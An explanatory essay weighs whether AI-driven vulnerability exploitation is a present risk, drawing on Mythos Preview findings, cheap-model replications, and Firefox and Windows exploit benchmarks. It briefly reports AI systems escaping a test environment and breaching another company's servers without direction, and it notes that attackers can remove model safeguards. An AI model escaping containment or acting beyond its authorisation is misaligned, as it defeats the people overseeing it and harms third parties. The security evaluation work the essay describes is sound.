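# Is AI-driven vulnerability exploitation a present cybersecurity risk?

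## What AI-driven exploitation is, and what would make it a present risk

AI-driven vulnerability exploitation is a computer attack in which an AI system, rather than a person, does most of the work of finding a flaw in software, building an attack on that flaw or carrying the attack out. Every large program has mistakes in it, and some of them let an outsider read private files or take over the machine. Security researchers and criminals were making a living from finding these flaws long before language models existed. The work is slow and few people are good at it, which has probably kept the number of attacks down. AI models that read code, write code and operate other programs could ease these constraints, and security agencies, AI companies and their critics disagree about whether they already have.

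People disagree about whether AI-driven exploitation is a present danger or a hypothetical one. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### From a flaw to control of a network

Suppose a company runs a file-transfer server that its customers use over the internet. The server is an internet-facing system, meaning a computer or service that anyone on the internet can reach. Its programmers set aside a fixed amount of memory for the name of each uploaded file but forgot to check that the name fits. This mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The IEEE, an engineers' association, notes in its account of the term that a vulnerability does no harm by itself. Harm also requires an attacker who is able to exploit the vulnerability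 and has a way to reach it.

Suppose someone reads the code, notices the missing check and sends the server a name that is far too long. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and crashes the server. This input is a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real but doesn't give the attacker control. To get control, the attacker has to shape the input precisely enough that the server runs the attacker's commands. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

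Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating them. The difference also affects how to read test scores. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, gives a model credit for causing a crash. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities, gives credit only if the model gets its own code to run. A high score on CyberGym therefore shows that a model can write proofs of concept, but doesn't show that it can break in.

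Modern software also has defences against exploitation, so a single flaw often gives an attacker only a partial capability, such as reading one region of memory. Security researchers call these capabilities exploit primitives. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes turning a vulnerability into primitives from combining primitives into a complete attack chain.

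If the exploit works, the attacker controls one server, which may hold nothing of value. The attacker then looks for other machines within reach, collects any passwords and keys on the server, and uses them or further exploits to move from machine to machine. The goal is to gain administrator rights, which let the attacker read, alter or lock nearly everything on the network. Any of these steps can fail or alert defenders.

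A flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know of it or has not yet fixed it. It becomes an N-day once it is publicly known and has a fix, but it stays open on any system where nobody has installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the fix shows where the flaw is. In the example, the new version of the server has a length check that the old version lacks, so anyone who compares the two knows where to look.

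Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure (or its fix) and its first known use in an attack. It is negative when the attack comes first. With the same thirty-day patching schedule, a company is protected from attackers who need sixty days but exposed for four weeks to attackers who need two.

### How much of the work the AI does

The person attacking the file-transfer server could ask a chatbot to explain memory errors or suggest which part of the code to read first. This is AI assistance rather than AI-driven exploitation, because the person still finds the flaw, builds the exploit and runs the intrusion.

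An attacker could also give a model the description of a known flaw, get back a working exploit and launch it by hand. The attack is still AI-driven because the model did most of the work of building the exploit. Or the attacker could name a target and a goal and leave the intrusion to an agent, an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. An attack framework is the software that connects the model to hacking tools.

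*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a taxonomy from the security company Sophos, uses different categories. In "AI-generated" attacks a person is in control and the AI assists, in "AI-augmented" attacks they share the work, and in "AI-orchestrated" attacks the AI runs the attack toward a goal set by a person. Sophos classes an exploit that a coding assistant writes and a human deploys as "AI-generated", the category with the least AI involvement. This suits defenders, who face the same code whoever wrote it, but it is less useful for judging whether AI changes the number of attacks. If writing the exploit was the step that needed an expert, a model that writes it has removed the main obstacle, even if a person still deploys it.

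Full autonomy is a much stronger claim than any of this. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars into six levels, from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, where AI handles every security task in all conditions without a person. At Level 2, the AI helps to plan and humans execute. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. It also distinguishes autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs, so a very independent agent can still perform very badly.

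The same product can also operate with different degrees of autonomy on different days. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, sensibly grades an incident by the authority the system exercised, not the maximum its maker advertises. It classes a coding agent that issued several consequential commands without individual approval as semi-autonomous, because the agent was working on a task a user had delegated. By that rule, an intrusion in which a person chose the victim and approved two or three key moves was not fully autonomous. It was still AI-driven if the AI did most of the rest.

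### Which cases count as exploiting a vulnerability

An agent that searches a network for a way in may find one that involves no programming mistake. Whether that counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition, and authorities differ. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions. The narrowest cover only errors in software. Broader ones include an organisation's procedures and internal controls, and one is just "the inability to withstand adversity". The definition given earlier, a flaw in software or its configuration, is closer to the one in *Vulnerability* by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. CERT/CC's entry lists configuration and design decisions as causes, alongside defects in code.

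An agent that takes over a system by chaining misconfigurations is exploiting a vulnerability, even if no line of code is faulty. For example, it might find a publicly readable storage folder containing a file with the address of an internal control page that requires no password. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, includes bugs, temporary glitches and misconfigurations among the weaknesses that can be exploited. VERIS, the vocabulary behind Verizon's annual report on data breaches, is stricter. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *action.hacking.variety.Exploit vuln*, the VERIS label for exploiting a vulnerability covers flaws in code, and the Center's mapping shows a separate label for misconfigurations. A breach statistic that follows VERIS will therefore count fewer cases of "vulnerability exploitation"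 than one that uses the broader definition.

An agent that logs in with an employee's password, which its operator bought from a thief, does not count as vulnerability exploitation, however much of the work the AI did and however bad the result. The server grants access because the password is correct, as its makers intended. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* treats the abuse of real credentials as a separate technique. A server that accepts a password with no second check is arguably badly configured, but taking that reasoning very far would make almost every break-in count as vulnerability exploitation, and the term would stop being useful.

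The forgotten access key is a harder case, but it counts as exploitation. A programmer left a key to the company's cloud account in a public code folder two years ago, and an agent finds it and uses it. The login looks exactly like one made with a bought password, but here the company's own set-up exposed the key. The company can repair that as it would any other vulnerability, by cancelling the key and closing the folder.

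These cases depend on where the credential came from. Using it counts as exploitation if a flaw in the victim's system exposed it, but not if someone bought it or tricked an employee into revealing it. Using a default password that nobody changed also counts as exploitation. UK Government Security's *Domain and vulnerability knowledge base* likewise lists such passwords as a misconfiguration, although VERIS, in the Center's mapping, groups them with stolen credentials. Long intrusions tend to combine exploitation with other methods. If an agent logs in to the first server with a bought password and then exploits a flaw there to gain administrator rights, only the second step is vulnerability exploitation.

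### Five tests of a present risk

ND-ISAC, an association through which US defence companies share threat information, quotes NIST's definition of risk as the extent to which a potential event threatens someone, which typically depends on how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. Because the event is only potential, a risk can be present before any harm has happened. A house with bad wiring has a fire risk today, even if it never burns. The definition leaves open how much evidence one needs before taking the likelihood seriously, and people seem to use at least five standards.

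The laboratory test is the easiest to pass. An AI system passes if it has exploited vulnerabilities under controlled conditions, either on a benchmark or in a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Epoch AI, describes its own ranges as several machines with vulnerabilities arranged in sequence, where an agent gets an objective and must find and carry out the whole attack path alone. Researchers can repeat such tests and compare models. However, they built the network and know that a way through exists, which no attacker can count on.

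The real-systems test requires the same thing on software or computers that people use, whether or not a criminal is involved. A researcher's model that finds a flaw in a popular browser passes the test, and so does accidental exploitation. After OpenAI systems got out of a test environment in July 2026, The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is 'unravelling'* (2026) applied this test when it said that an AI system breaching another company's servers without human direction "isn't a hypothetical anymore".

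Sceptics often apply an attacker-use test, meaning they want to see attackers using the technology. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that a frontier model found and exploited zero-days in testing. It still calls AI-powered zero-days a "hypothetical" threat to defenders because of the gap between what works in a laboratory and what attackers deploy.

The harm test is whether AI has measurably added to the damage. It is the hardest test to pass, and would be hard even if the harm were large, because it requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which the same criminals had no AI. Some of them would have got in anyway. Loose counting makes the comparison even harder. Sophos gives the hypothetical headline that AI-related incidents are up 300%, and calls it meaningless if the figure counts both a chatbot's phishing email and a coding agent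 that installed a tainted component by mistake.

The final test, the decision test, is whether anyone should be doing something differently now. This depends on lead times as much as on threats. If replacing an old system takes a year, a danger that is a year away already calls for a decision. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes a similar approach; its summary says AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

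Many disagreements about whether AI-driven exploitation is a present risk are between people who apply different tests. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported an end-to-end cyberattack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes a reply from Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, that this "doesn't remove the risk", since attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. The two statements could both be true, because the first is about fully autonomous attacks and the second is about attackers using AI with less autonomy.

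The same applies to officials whose warnings seem to go beyond their evidence. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported at the start of November that the NCSC's head was warning of a surge in incidents, while experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Someone who applies the harm test will find that warning alarmist. It is consistent under the decision test, though whether it was right depends on the case for acting before anyone has measured the harm.

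The claim that the risk is hypothetical is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the degree of AI involvement and the test for whether a risk is present.

### The argument in premises

The full case that AI-driven exploitation is a present risk, one that should change what defenders do, runs as follows:

1. AI systems can find vulnerabilities that nobody knew about.
2. AI systems can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits.
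3. AI agents can carry an attack through a whole network with little or no human help.
4. Attackers use these abilities against real organisations.
5. AI systems succeed often enough, and cheaply enough, that their failures do not keep defenders safe.
6. This use adds to the harm that attackers would have done anyway.
7. Defenders who wait for clearer proof of that added harm will lose more by waiting than they save.

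Therefore defenders should treat AI-driven exploitation as a risk they face today.

The case does not depend on every premise. If the third were false, criminals could still do plenty of damage with exploits that a model wrote and a person launched. They could also still exploit every N-day during its patch gap if the first were false. The fourth premise matters more, and it depends partly on access, because AI developers put safeguards on their models. These make a model refuse harmful requests, or detect and block them. Attackers can try to get around the safeguards, or they can use an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it and remove its restrictions.

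The stronger the evidence for the sixth premise, that AI has already added to the harm, the less the conclusion depends on the seventh, about acting under uncertainty. If that evidence stays thin, the conclusion depends mostly on the seventh premise, and therefore on how much early action costs. Faster patching helps a company even if the AI threat turns out smaller than feared, but rebuilding a network from scratch risks much more money.

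## Can AI find unknown vulnerabilities?

AI systems have found thousands of previously unreported vulnerabilities, including some in code that experts had been reading for decades. Most critics of the AI companies' figures accept this, but they dispute how many of the reported flaws are real and serious, and whether finding them requires a restricted model or can be done with one that anybody can run at home.

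### Why false positives matter

A reported vulnerability is unconfirmed until somebody checks it, and checking it can take more effort than finding it. An exploit is easier to verify because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

Suppose a program consists of 10,000 functions, the small blocks of code that make up software, and ten of them are vulnerable. A model reads every function, catches nine of the ten flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It produces about 509 reports, of which nine are real. At an hour per report, one person would need three months to check them all. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the sound functions, it would find the same nine flaws but produce only about 19 reports, which would take half a week to check.

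Software tools can automatically confirm some kinds of bugs. For example, they can detect when a program accesses memory that it shouldn't, so a model can test a suspected memory error by running the program and checking whether a tool detects it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give this as one reason they focused on memory errors. When their company, Anthropic, sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, all of them turned out to be real. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a page that doesn't ask for a password when it should, usually can't be confirmed so simply. The tools that detect memory errors also can't determine whether a bug is serious.

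### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues describe tests in which researchers put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code and a prompt of about a paragraph telling it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test for them. It then reported either a flaw with a proof of concept or nothing. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy screened out trivial reports.

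The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet traffic. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so it is fairer to count the whole search. That took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, though the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit.

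Anthropic also claimed to have found thousands of other vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of the four usual grades. It withheld nearly all the details because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not yet check most of the claim. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had them in April.

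Anthropic's contractors had checked 198 reports by then. They agreed exactly with the model's severity grade in 89% of them and came within one grade in 98%. From this sample, the company estimated that the remaining reports included over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. The estimate is reliable only if the 198 reports resemble the rest, and they may not, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first.

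Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, provides a larger sample. It reports 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Applying 62.4% to all 6,202 gives the company's new estimate of nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This largely supports the claim of "thousands", although the model often rated severity too high.

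In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from the vulnerability-tracking firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. After almost five months, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings and 247 that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers 51.3%.

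Garrity's comparison is strong evidence that Claude exaggerates severity, but weaker evidence that the bugs don't exist, partly because Anthropic and its critics count different things. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) valid, while more than 80% of the candidates were still waiting for an outside review. "Valid" here includes bugs that someone else had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code rarely runs. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Its 5,087 reports to maintainers had led to 629 patches.

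### Can cheap models find the same bugs?

AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding flaws, replied to Anthropic within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. This was a 17-year-old bug that gives an outsider full control of some machines running FreeBSD, another operating system. Fort isolated the function containing the bug and gave it to the models, and all eight recognised the flaw. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words). The models did worse on the subtler OpenBSD bug. One reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, but another described the code as robust.

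Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. He also acknowledged that the experiment did not show cheap models finding the bug unaided. AISLE had given the models the relevant function, a tiny part of the operating system, and told them what it was for and which value came from the network.

A critic then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE repeated this check with six models, three times each, and published the results. All six found the bug in the old code every time. Only one correctly judged the repaired code safe every time, and three flagged it as vulnerable on every run. This makes "eight out of eight" much weaker evidence that the models can recognize vulnerabilities, since a model that calls everything vulnerable would get the same score.

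The security company Semgrep ran a test without the hints. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave three leading commercial models and two open-source models the whole file containing each bug and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each of the two bugs, and none of the 80 attempts fully identified the bug. The results were much better when the researchers supplied only the relevant function. On the FreeBSD bug, all three commercial models then named the right function as their main finding in every attempt. Even the whole-file test gave the models a head start, because somebody had already picked the right file out of thousands.

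AISLE responded by building a scanner that doesn't need anyone to pick the file. Fort describes it in *System Over Model* as deliberately crude. For every file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, uses it to look for flaws, and then tries several times to disprove each finding. The scanner processed about 35,000 files from the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system in ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after these checks. AISLE used coding assistants to review the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one. Another, a memory error that appeared to be about 26 years old, was still under investigation. AISLE spent less than $100 on AI models for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD.

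In a separate test on the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD bug, six models running in this scanner found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18, with far fewer false alarms than before. However, AISLE already knew what it was looking for, and Fort says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that the company's full system had found in other software.

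An independent replication gives a better idea of what using such a scanner is like. In the blog post *System Over Model, Tested*, security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models that each run on a single consumer graphics card. Neither model's final list included the famous bug. In repeat runs on just the file containing the bug, one model found it in all 17, and the other model's finding survived review in 11 of 14. So the models could usually find the bug, and the first misses were largely bad luck.

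False positives were a harder problem. One model's final list had 30 supposedly valid findings, but when the author checked them all against the source code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the bug he was looking for. He then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the list to five. When he tested this step separately on the famous bug, it kept the bug all five times. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

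Cheap models can evidently recognise some of the bugs that made Mythos Preview famous, and with good software around them they can find new ones. They also produce more bad reports that somebody has to sort through. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested the patched cases on two stronger public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and similarly concluded that the building blocks are already public but are still hard to make work reliably. All these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells models, while AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools that are worth more if finding vulnerabilities takes more than a good model.

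### More capability or more searching?

Epoch AI tried to measure the effect of Mythos Preview by counting publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The true rise was probably larger, because vulnerabilities take time to reach the public record.

However, the search had also expanded. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was funding its own programme. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

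Older models were good at finding unknown vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them of high severity, and that Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in other well-tested software. That was in March, a month before the Mythos announcement. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the model without knowing how much longer Mozilla searched.

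Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview is perhaps as good as an elite human researcher at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were already very good. It thought the new model's main advantages were fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. The claim about severity seems less certain after Garrity's comparison, although older models may have judged severity even less accurately.

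Its best evidence for this verdict came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and servers worldwide. Curl has 176,000 lines of code and a very careful security team, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the preceding eight to ten months. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code and sent him a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Stenberg counts three as false positives and one as "just a bug". The scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

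Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools. But in the same piece he wrote that "all modern AI models are good at this now" and that projects which don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first.

### Discovery since the summer

The rest of curl's year casts doubt on Epoch AI's inference from the curl result that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. Some of the 81 may be in new code, but probably not most, so one scan by one model is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

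In Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the same maintainer describes an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, which arrived on 5 November after curl joined a free Anthropic scanning service. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs and one as completely wrong, because the proposed fix would have created the flaw the report warned about. Only 11% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, but 41 of the 45 identified something that needed fixing. The gap is partly due to the curl team having recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

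Stenberg says that AI-generated reports of nonexistent vulnerabilities, once a serious problem, practically vanished in spring 2026. The reports that replaced them are harder to deal with because they are mostly accurate and number in the hundreds. Other projects face the same sorting problem. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

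Curl's recent flaws are mostly minor, but this isn't true of AI discoveries in general. Kovacs (2026), in the news report *Google*, covers Google's finding that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, which is among the most serious kinds of flaw. In November, Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that a single $1.2 million run on the core of the Linux operating system produced the 948 exploits and a patch for every flaw. By then, even Schneier (2026) was writing of "a new world" in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, though he was responding to an unsourced social media post about the number of critical bugs.

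Finding vulnerabilities also takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. It took him six hours.

AI-driven discovery is more dangerous if cheap and open-weight models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, though some people who call Mythos Preview overhyped seem to think this makes the danger smaller. If only one model could find these flaws, its maker could limit the danger by controlling who uses it, but nobody can withdraw a capability that many models share. Anthropic acknowledges in its May update that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Weaker models' findings need more checking, but this probably hurts attackers less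 than maintainers, because maintainers have to deal with every credible report, while attackers can discard the bad ones and stop at the first that works.

An attacker still has to turn the flaw into an attack, and in the first half of 2026 this rarely happened. The Next Web reported in July that VulnCheck had identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI assistance, and had confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them.

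## Can AI turn a vulnerability into a working exploit?

AI systems can turn many known vulnerabilities into working exploits, including those in the browsers and operating systems that most people use. Two years ago they did this mostly with flaws in web software, and even those results were open to doubt. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how closely the published tests resemble an attack on a computer with its normal defences switched on.

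### The 2024 experiment with GPT-4

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran an early, widely reported test. ("One-day" is another term for N-day.) Their agent was 91 lines of code that connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a browser, a command line and web search. They gave it 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, most of them in web software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, while nine other models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%).

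The 87% figure is the share of vulnerabilities exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Each attempt cost $3.52 on average, so each successful exploit cost an average of $8.80, including failed attempts. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert working for half an hour. If an expert can exploit these vulnerabilities in half an hour, they are not very hard to exploit.

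Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, objected that exploits for these flaws were already public. Since the agent could search the web, it may have found and adapted someone else's exploit. The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. It can't have memorized exploits for those nine, but it could still have found them online.

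GPT-4's results without the descriptions also fit Rohlf's reading. It correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one of them, so it apparently needed the published information to write the exploits as well as to find the flaws.

AI systems did better in later experiments. A follow-up study, abstracted in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, found that teams of AI agents could exploit real flaws that nobody had described to them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* reports that AI systems wrote more than 40 working exploits in another experiment. Most of the tasks took under an hour, and a standard attempt cost around $30. The hardest exploit, which got past several modern defences, took just over three hours and cost about $50.

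### 181 exploits for Firefox

Firefox was a much harder target. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. For their April 2026 assessment, Carlini and colleagues had models try to write exploits for these flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 other attempts.

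However, nearly all of the 181 complete exploits relied on the same two bugs. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's fuller results, puts Mythos Preview's rate of full or partial success at 84%. That implies about 250 attempts, of which about 72% produced a complete exploit. When Anthropic removed the two bugs from the test, the rate of complete exploits fell to 4.4%.

The 72% therefore mostly measures how reliably Mythos Preview exploits two easy flaws in Firefox, not its chance of exploiting any given flaw. That reliability is still useful to an attacker, who picks the easiest flaw available.

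Mythos Preview also keeps its advantage over earlier models without the two bugs. It still got at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, against 7.6% for Opus 4.6, which produced almost no complete exploits. Across the whole test, Mythos Preview turned four different bugs into complete exploits, and Opus 4.6 only one. A 4.4% success rate is low, but somebody who can run a few dozen attempts would probably get an exploit.

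Critics also pointed out that the test left out important protections. The test ran the JavaScript engine on its own, but in the real browser the engine runs inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. An attacker who takes over the engine usually needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox. This objection is correct, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over a Firefox user's computer by itself.

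Carlini and colleagues do report another case, involving an unnamed browser, in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They withheld the details of this exploit too. They also report failures. For example, the model found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

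### From a published fix to an exploit

The Firefox test started from bugs that an AI model had found, but criminals more often start from a fix that a software maker has just published. Anthropic tested this approach in April by giving its Mythos Preview model 100 known flaws in the core of Linux. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and, for more than half of those, wrote exploits that raised an attacker's privileges. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

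In June, Xiao and colleagues published a more careful study, which covered Firefox and Windows. The Firefox part used 18 security fixes for the JavaScript engine. For each fix, the model got:

- the change to the code, without the test that Mozilla's programmers had written to check the repair
- the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating
- two copies of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release containing it.

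The model worked with a command line and a text editor but no internet access, so it couldn't look up an exploit as GPT-4 might have done. Six models each had three attempts at each fix, with a limit of three million tokens per attempt. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old engine but not the repaired one.

Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were ready within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8, a model without Mythos Preview's access restrictions, wrote 11, and the older Opus 4.5 wrote two. Given 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

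Xiao and colleagues then asked the models to write exploits, again with three attempts per flaw. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine's JavaScript programs can't normally reach, and fail on the repaired engine. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none. The models differed much more in their ability to write exploits than in their ability to cause crashes.

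Windows is harder to attack in this way because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The 21 flaws in this part were in the Windows kernel, and all became public after the models' training data ended. Each would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. For each flaw, the model got the compiled program from before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, public labels for those functions, and Microsoft's short notice about the flaw. It could test its work on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version.

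The researchers graded each submission by running it from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine. A proof of concept had to crash Windows, and an exploit had to give that account full system privileges. An AI grader also reran the exploits and looked for cheating, such as tampering with the test or using a different flaw.

Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept that crashed Windows for 18 of the 21 flaws. The first took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and about $2,200 in model fees. The model turned eight of the flaws into full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model wrote a full exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close several times. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

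The study's conclusion goes somewhat further than its results. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator without specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". But the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and this figure uses the fastest of the three attempts at each flaw and assumes that work on every flaw starts at the same time. The study produced no exploit for more than half of the flaws in both of its parts.

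The claim about expertise has more support. Carlini and colleagues had already reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. But those engineers had experts' software and an unrestricted model, which most people don't.

### What faster exploits do to the patch gap

Mozilla publishes the code of a fix before it ships the repaired browser. For the vulnerability in Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit, the gap was 18 days. If an attacker starts work as soon as the code appears and has an exploit an hour later, users are exposed for nearly 18 days because there is no repaired version to install. If the attacker needs a month, anyone who updates promptly will already be protected from the exploit.

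Microsoft, by contrast, usually publishes a Windows fix and its update together, but companies install updates in stages so that a faulty one doesn't stop every computer at once. Xiao and colleagues take their timetable from Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages this process and is probably faster than most companies. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the computers, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

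In a company with 1,000 computers, 100 have not been offered the update after a week. Many of the other 900 may have received it but not yet restarted, and an exploit can keep working on them until they do. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of the computers received the update.

The number of days for which a computer is exposed is the time until the fix is in place minus the time the attacker needs:

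| Time the attacker needs | Firefox user who updates on day 18 | Windows computer that restarts on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 14 days | 4 days | 0 days |
| 1 day | 17 days | 10 days |

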